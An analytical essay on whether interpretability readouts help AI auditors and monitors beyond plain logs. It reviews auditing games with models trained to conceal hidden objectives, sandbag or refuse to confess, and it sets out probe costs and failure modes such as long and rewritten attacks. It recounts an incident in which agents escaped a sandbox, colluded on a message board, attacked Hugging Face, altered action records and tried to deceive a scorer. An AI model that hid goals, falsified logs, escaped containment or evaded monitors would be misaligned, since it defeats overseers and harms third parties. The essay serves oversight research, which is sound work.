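A developer who installs a monitor has already decided what it should catch, such as sabotage or lying. An auditor doesn't know what is wrong with the model, or whether anything is, so the hard part is often thinking of the right test. Suppose a model misbehaves only when someone asks about AI legislation, and one in 1,000 of the auditor's prompts is about that. An auditor who tries 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing the behavior.

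A readout can shorten this search even if it is usually wrong. If it suggests ten themes and only one, AI legislation, is right, the auditor can try 20 prompts on each. The 180 prompts on the wrong themes are wasted, but the 20 on AI legislation will probably expose the behavior, with the model's replies as proof. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that used interpretability tools to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model.

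An experimenter can measure how much a readout helps auditors find hidden goals by comparing how often they reach the right conclusion with and without it.

### The first blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

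The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training as a stand-in for human raters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that learned its objective in two stages. Its training text first included invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model is exploiting what it learned about reward models, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

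Anyone who searched the training data for "reward model" could find the secret, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents replayed the game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. A single agent won 13% of the time, and its creators say both the interpretability tools and the search were key to winning.

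But those tools depended on the training data too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. They suspect the first autoencoder worked partly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Anthropic says more generally that its earlier tools helped auditors by leading them back to the data.

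In the replay, the researchers raised the win rate from 13% to 42% without any new tool by running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings. Both rates may be somewhat high because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents.

### The same model without its training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the game to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could talk to the target and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. They trained both autoencoders on generic text that didn't include the invented documents.

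Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the reply, and applied the NLA to that reply. Some of the resulting descriptions included the explanation that the behavior was an instance of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model biases, and using it did not reliably help agents in any condition.

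The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the early data, which contained the invented documents. The agents with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to attribute the problem to later training and search there first.

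This is the best evidence so far that a readout can help an auditor find a hidden motive, but several choices favored the NLA:

- The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model did not produce reward-model terms, although they often mentioned specific biases. An auditor who didn't know the answer could easily have chosen the later layer.
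- To win, an agent had to show that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases. This is a claim about the model's knowledge, which a readout is well placed to support. The team also changed the grading instructions to give more credit for evidence from internals, because the earlier version had undervalued it.
- The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its own weights had absorbed the invented documents. It may have recognized the chocolate and recalled the Oxford study by itself, without reading the idea from the activation.

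The last possibility would still count as success for an auditor, who would have learned the model's secret. But the NLA would have worked less as a readout than as a copy of the target that no longer concealed the secret. An experimenter could check this by running the original Haiku 3.5 on the same recipe and giving its activations to the same verbalizer. If the descriptions still mentioned reward-model biases, the information would be coming from the verbalizer.

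### AuditBench

The NLA result comes from a single target model, whereas AuditBench has 56. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a trigger. For example, one model favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

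To instill each behavior, the team trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained a second set on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behavior.

Many of the models then confessed when asked, so the team trained them not to. An automated attacker collected prompts and reply openings that drew confessions from a model instructed to act as if it had the hidden behavior. Another model rewrote the confessions to remove the secret. The team trained half of the models on the rewritten replies with ordinary fine-tuning. It trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to write. The KTO models confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviors, two ways of training them in and two ways of suppressing confessions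 gives 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 setups, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any matched the hidden behavior. The team ran it 16 times on each target model in each setup.

Three of the tools changed how the agent sampled text. Besides prefilling, it could use user sampling, in which the target wrote the user's next message, and text completion, in which the target continued a piece of raw text outside the chat format. Each tool also had a batch version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs and the agent received all the results. These are the average success rates over all 56 models:

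| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The other internal tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, and a second kind of steering based on openings that had led to confessions.

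The effect of the five internal tools depended on how the target model was trained. On models trained on documents and then given ordinary fine-tuning against confessing, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and given the same fine-tuning, success stayed at about 34%. On the KTO models, the tools lowered success by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. Over all 56 models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

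Steering toward honesty accounts for much of this poor average. On the first class of models, it did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four internal tools must have averaged about 51%, or 11 points better than chat alone. Most of that gain came from the activation oracles and the second kind of steering, since the logit lens and sparse autoencoder helped little on any class. Both kinds of steering return altered replies, not readouts, so the average over all five tools is a poor measure of how much readouts help.

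Even so, batch text completion did far better on the same models, at 86.6%, and reached 82.6% on the document-trained KTO models. Since its overall rate was 58.0%, it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. The difference is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will write similar documents when it gets raw text to continue. The training against confession used chat, so it didn't prevent this. An auditor can't count on this method to find a goal that arose by accident, because nobody would have described that goal in the training data.

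The KTO models trained on conversations were the hardest to audit. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### Why accurate evidence did not help the agent

Sheshadri's team also tested each tool without the agent by running it on fixed inputs and asking a language model that knew the hidden behavior whether each output was strong evidence of that behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, which the team calls the tool-to-agent gap.

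One cause was that the agent didn't use the tools enough. It never called the plain text completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often chose openings that the target would probably have written anyway. The batch versions helped largely by doing this work for it.

Other tools distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to ask about ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, agents identified the model that protects animals in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 with chat alone. Steering toward honesty made models admit to misconduct they had never learned, which led agents to pursue false leads.

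The agents also had to form a hypothesis from the evidence, which is harder than recognizing evidence for a known answer. One target cheats on impossible coding problems by writing the expected test results into its program. One of its sparse autoencoder features represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knew the secret would see the connection, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code. They made similar mistakes with ordinary text: when Petri's summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

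Sometimes the agent did get the idea it needed from a readout. One model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when it discusses specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and fine-tuned not to confess, an agent with only chat access identified this behavior in one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoder features, some of which concerned AI governance, it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with batch prefilling and batch text completion, so it could have done at least as well without access to the model's internals.

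No internal tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Batch user sampling, in which the target writes the user's messages, succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the target treated such users.

Part of the gap may be due to the limits of Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve. But a more capable agent would also make better use of ordinary chat, so its success with a readout could rise even if the readout adds no more than before.

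### Activation oracles and secret-keeping models

*Activation Oracles* describes how its researchers fine-tuned a copy of the target to answer questions about activations. The oracle receives a prompt with one placeholder token for each activation, followed by a question. At an early layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, scaled to the same length:

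h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples. It learned to answer questions about system prompts, to classify texts, and to predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. None of the training activations came from a model with a secret.

The researchers then tested it on the secret-keeping models from *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (Cywiński et al., 2025). Twenty of these models play a word game with a secret word, and the others conceal either a belief about the user's gender or an encoded instruction in the prompt.

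In the word game, the oracle identified the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads the target's internals. For the encoded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. In all three settings, the best method that doesn't read internals was to have the target finish a user message that began with words such as "The secret is". The oracle beat this method in two of the three settings.

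These tests gave the oracle an easier job than an auditor has. The experimenters knew what kind of secret each model kept, so they could ask about it directly. They wrote two questions for each setting and used separate prompts to choose the better one. In AuditBench, by contrast, the oracle answered the same general question five times at every token of 50 generic prompts, and the agent had to find the useful answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a question can mislead an oracle by suggesting an answer, which the oracle can invent support for. In tests of oracles they trained themselves, simple wording changes moved the scores by up to 10%.

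*Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a way to make such answers easier to check. One network compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second network answers the question from that list alone. An auditor can then see which concepts the second network could have used.

The secrets in these tests were also partly exposed in the prompts and outputs. The encoded instructions use base64, a standard encoding with no key, so anyone with the full prompt and a decoder can read them, although *Activation Oracles* states that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. The word-game models give hints about their secret word, so an auditor who plays the game gets evidence from every reply. The oracle had the harder and more interesting task of finding the word in activations from prompts that did not mention it, but an auditor would have no reason to accept that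 restriction.

### Deliberate underperformance

Ordinary replies can reveal much less when a model underperforms on purpose, because its wrong answers may look exactly like a weaker model's. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (2025) describes a game that Taylor and colleagues built around this problem at the UK AI Security Institute. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough for the auditors to identify the underperforming models.

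That failure leaves room for a readout to help but doesn't show that one would. An auditor with white-box access could also fine-tune the model on correct answers and see whether its scores jump, which requires no readout.

### Why the results conflict

How researchers train a behavior into a model affects which tools can find it. In AuditBench, internal tools helped most on models trained on documents and taught not to confess through ordinary fine-tuning. When KTO was used instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the tools hurt performance. The training against confession used only text attacks, so it was not designed to defeat readouts. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also concludes that interpretability results depend strongly on how the model was trained.

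The NLA succeeded on a model that had also been trained on invented documents. This was the easier class for every kind of tool in AuditBench, so the win rate of 12% to 15% may not carry over to models trained only on demonstrations. It is unclear which class is more like a naturally misaligned model. A model that had only been rewarded for bad behavior would not have been trained on descriptions of it, but one trained on a lot of text about AI misconduct might resemble the document-trained models.

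Some tests also let the auditor compare the target with the same model before the behavior was trained in. *How to train your model organism* runs activation oracles and the logit lens on the target's activations and on the difference between the two models' activations. Subtracting removes most of what the prompt contributes and leaves the effects of training. A developer auditing its own model has earlier versions to subtract, but may not know which ones predate the goal.

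The auditor's task also differed between the studies. Every AuditBench behavior appears in the model's replies once somebody sets up the right situation, so a tool that generates many varied situations has an advantage. In the reward-model game, the auditor has to find the motive behind the behavior. Frequent mentions of chocolate are consistent with many motives, and the model conceals the real one. The NLA helped agents connect the odd habits to reward-model bias, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

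The tools available to the baseline matter at least as much. In AuditBench, plain chat reached 35.5%, and batches of varied inputs raised this to more than 50%. On the first class of models, activation oracles did better than chat but much worse than batch text completion, so a study that compared them only with chat would have found a gain. The published NLA comparison varies access to the NLA, the sparse autoencoder and the training data, but no condition adds a tool that generates batches of inputs. The figure of less than 3% may therefore understate what an auditor could do without access to the model's internals. Text completion would be an especially strong baseline because the target was trained on documents that state its secret.

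The small number of models limits all of these comparisons. More runs on the reward-model target would make the win rate for that target more precise but would reveal little about other targets. Each class in AuditBench has only 14 models, so a change on one model can noticeably shift the class average. Sparse autoencoder features raised success on the AI-regulation model from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. That change alone added about 3 points to the tool's average for the class, which is as large as many of the differences between tools.

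None of these games measures how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Every target in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, and an agent wins even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. In a real audit, each wrong guess wastes time and could delay a release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models. A human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both benign ones. Random labeling would get all five right one time in 32. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so this test was easier than AuditBench in the respect that matters most for readouts.

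## Cost and reliability in deployment

An auditor can spend days on a single model, but a monitor in deployment has to check every conversation, often while the model is still writing. A strong text monitor may cost too much to run on all of them. In that case, an interpretability readout can be worth installing if it is cheaper, even if everything it detects is already in the log.

### Why a probe costs so little

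A text monitor about as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of the service, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A probe adds very little cost because it reuses the model's own activations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example with a 27-billion-parameter model, which they take to have 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A linear probe that reads every layer needs one multiplication and one addition for each of these numbers, so the total for each token is

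2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations.

Using the rule of thumb of two operations per parameter, a small text classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The monitored model needs about 54 billion, so the classifier adds about 15% to the computation and the probe adds less than 0.001%.

These figures leave out the cost of labeling examples, training the probe and building it into the service. A probe also has to run while the model does. At two bytes per number, saving all the activations in this example would take about 377 megabytes for every thousand tokens, so an operator usually has to decide in advance what to probe for. A log takes little space, and a new text monitor can read it months later.

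### Screening all traffic with a probe

An operator can use a probe to decide which conversations a text monitor checks. A hypothetical service handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are bad. The text monitor costs one cent per conversation, catches 80% of the bad ones and falsely flags 1% of the others. Running it on every conversation costs $10,000 a day.

The operator adds a probe that costs $1 a day and sets a loose threshold, so that the probe sends the monitor 90% of the bad conversations and 5% of the good ones. The monitor now reads 50,850 conversations (900 bad and 49,950 good), which costs about $509. If the monitor catches 80% of the 900 bad ones, the probe and monitor together catch 720.

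| Arrangement | Daily cost | Bad conversations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor on everything | $10,000 | 800 | 9,990 |
| Text monitor on a random 5.1% | $509 | 41 | 508 |
| Probe, then text monitor | $510 | 720 | 500 |

An operator with only $510 a day to spend would catch about 18 times as many bad conversations with the probe as without it. The text monitor makes every final decision, so this gain doesn't require the probe to provide any information missing from the log.

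The figure of 720 assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently. If the monitor would have caught all 100 cases that the probe misses, the pair would catch 700. If the monitor would have missed all 100, the pair would catch 800.

When a text monitor has to confirm every alarm from a probe, the two together can't catch more than the monitor would catch alone at the same threshold. But they raise far fewer false alarms, so the operator can lower the monitor's threshold for the conversations it reads. In some systems, the probe's score also affects the final decision. Kramár and colleagues clear prompts with low probe scores, flag those with high scores and send only the middle range to a text monitor.

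### Evidence from production systems

The main production studies are about dangerous requests and replies, which a capable reader could recognize from the text. The studies therefore provide more evidence about the cost of interpretability readouts than about whether they reveal information missing from the text.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that Anthropic built to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes. When the score is high enough, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In a month-long trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The system needed about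 40 times less computation than running a single text classifier on every exchange.

Most of the compute saving comes from replacing the first-stage text classifier with a probe. An earlier version screened traffic with a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If reading everything with the second-stage classifier takes 1 unit of compute, that version took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% reduces the total to about 0.055, roughly one eighth of the earlier version's, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

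Live traffic can't show how many attacks the system missed, so Anthropic also paid people to attack it. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Earlier testing of the version without a probe had found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. A single discovery is also compatible with a true rate three times the earlier one. The test therefore doesn't establish that the probe made the system more robust, or that it did no harm, and the comparison is weaker still because the two versions guarded different models.

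False alarms may have become slightly more common. The system with the probe flagged 0.050% of live traffic, compared with 0.036% for the version without it. In separate tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe alone beat the smaller text classifier and almost matched the one based on Haiku. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers, apparently because the probe's errors were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's. The probe may have added signal that the text lacked, or it may have benefited from reading the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than Haiku. A text classifier as capable as Sonnet might have produced the same improvement, but it would have taken much more compute to run.

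Google's probes are designed to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues score detectors by a weighted error that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the less capable Flash-Lite when those models were used as text monitors. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. When it passed on about 8% of prompts to Flash, the pair had a lower error than either alone. The team also reports beating Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost.

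The confidence intervals for most of these settings overlap, and the team compared the settings on the test data, which biases the comparison toward the best-looking pair. Google used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but the error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

A probe that filters traffic for a text monitor needs a fairly strict threshold to save a lot of compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that uses about a million times less compute than a text monitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best text monitor. The paper suggests using the probe as a first filter, where a false-positive rate of 20% to 40% might be acceptable. At those rates, the text monitor still has to read 20% to 40% of ordinary traffic, so the filter reduces compute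 at most fivefold.

The paper's method of choosing conversations for the text monitor would also need changing in deployment. It selects those with probe scores closest to the median. This works on the paper's test sets, where half the conversations are high-stakes and the median falls between the two groups. If only 1% were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary conversations, and the text monitor would mostly review those.

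### When the topic, length or model changes

These savings last only as long as the probe keeps working on new traffic. A 2026 replication of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes tested how well they transfer between topics. It used five models with one to nine billion parameters and three of the original datasets, which cover deceptive roleplay, concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, the mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across the 30 tests in which a probe was trained on one dataset and tested on another, the mean was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing.

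Probes trained on roleplay did especially badly on deliberate underperformance, with five AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Reversing their scores would have given AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.84, but an operator would need labeled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them. The other 25 results average only about 0.52.

The small models only processed replies written by Llama 3.3 70B, so the probes could not have been detecting the small models' own intention to deceive. The datasets also differ in format, with free-form dialogues for roleplay and multiple-choice answers for underperformance. Within the underperformance dataset, even the probe on the one-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which suggests that it had found a shortcut. The replication is therefore good evidence that a high score on one dataset can fail to predict performance on others, but weak evidence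 about larger models that are themselves lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better transfer with larger and more varied training data.

Length can defeat a probe even when the topic stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then hid harmful requests in prompts padded with code. Their ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These are the error rates, in percent:

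| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 47.6 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 43.4 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |
| Chosen probe | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 20.7 |

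The averaging probe fails because a 100-token request contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average over a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but it still missed most of the long attacks. Taking the highest score avoids the dilution but gives a long prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each position independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, 59% of harmless 900,000-token prompts would trigger at least one.

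The chosen probe takes weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest. This solved most of the length problem without any long training examples, but the probe still missed far more of the rewritten attacks than Flash did. Text monitors can fail on long prompts too; Flash-Lite missed 55% of the long attacks. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its misses to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much.

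A new model version usually needs a new probe, because the same pattern of numbers may mean something different in the new model, and activations may change in length. A text monitor can work on the new model's logs without modification. A developer can reuse the labeled transcripts to train the new probe but still has to check its threshold, since thresholds set in advance failed on two of the models in Hollinsworth and colleagues' hint test.

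In the high-stakes study, adding just 32 labeled conversations from the new setting improved the probe, and adding more made it outperform Llama 3.3 70B used as a text monitor. An operator also needs to notice when the probe starts to fail. The text monitor could check a random sample of the conversations the probe cleared, but in the hypothetical service, only about one in 10,000 of those would be bad. Regularly inserting known bad cases would reveal a decline sooner, provided they resemble real ones.

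Training a model against a readout can degrade the readout, because the model may learn to avoid detection without giving up the behavior.

### Altered and unread logs in the Hugging Face incident

The value of readouts over logs also depends on whether the logs stay reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

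METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained altered records of what the agents had done. Every alteration METR found was a small, obvious test, but METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher and can't rule out subtler changes.

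OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. Both could be right if OpenAI's monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR got.

The transcripts were also incomplete. METR checked for gaps by picking 100 messages from the board at random and searching the transcripts for the actions that posted them. It estimates that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An evaluator who compares a readout with the logs should likewise check the logs against an independent record, because an altered or missing entry can make a text monitor look worse than it is or cause a case to be mislabeled.

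The agents showed no sign of altering their chains of thought, and they wrote openly about trying to deceive the automated scorer. A monitor that read this reasoning could therefore have learned that the record of actions was unreliable, evidence that a monitor limited to actions would not have had. This protection would be weaker for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes writes little or no reasoning.

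A probe might also have detected that an agent's activations represented a false record as false, but the incident provides no evidence either way. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that neither report mentions activations. METR could not have tested this afterward on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

The more basic failure was that nobody monitored the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already ran chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI claims in both documents that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

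That claim comes from a test run after the fact. OpenAI says that it used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall on the kinds of behavior involved, but doesn't give a false-alarm rate alongside the claim. A monitor tuned on an incident should catch that incident. Still, the claim is plausible because the reasoning was explicit. One agent wrote that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized".

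Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is more skeptical of chain-of-thought monitoring, because Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that the AI models investigators used to analyze the logs were often wrong or missed key details. METR describes similar problems. One of its AI analysts left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. But reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over several days is much harder than noticing that one of them is attacking another company, so these errors are stronger evidence that people will struggle to interpret an alarm than that a monitor would fail to raise one.

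OpenAI did get alarms from other systems. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to agents that were in the same kind of evaluation and were already using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. A more accurate detector would not have helped unless someone had responded differently.

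OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation runs that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that cost is a likely reason developers had not already applied text monitors to agents like these, though they say they can't be sure. OpenAI's technical report says only that its earlier monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads. If cost was the obstacle, developers could have used a probe to choose which runs a text monitor should read. But the agents had already written down what they were doing, so the first step was to read those logs, before looking for information found only in activations.
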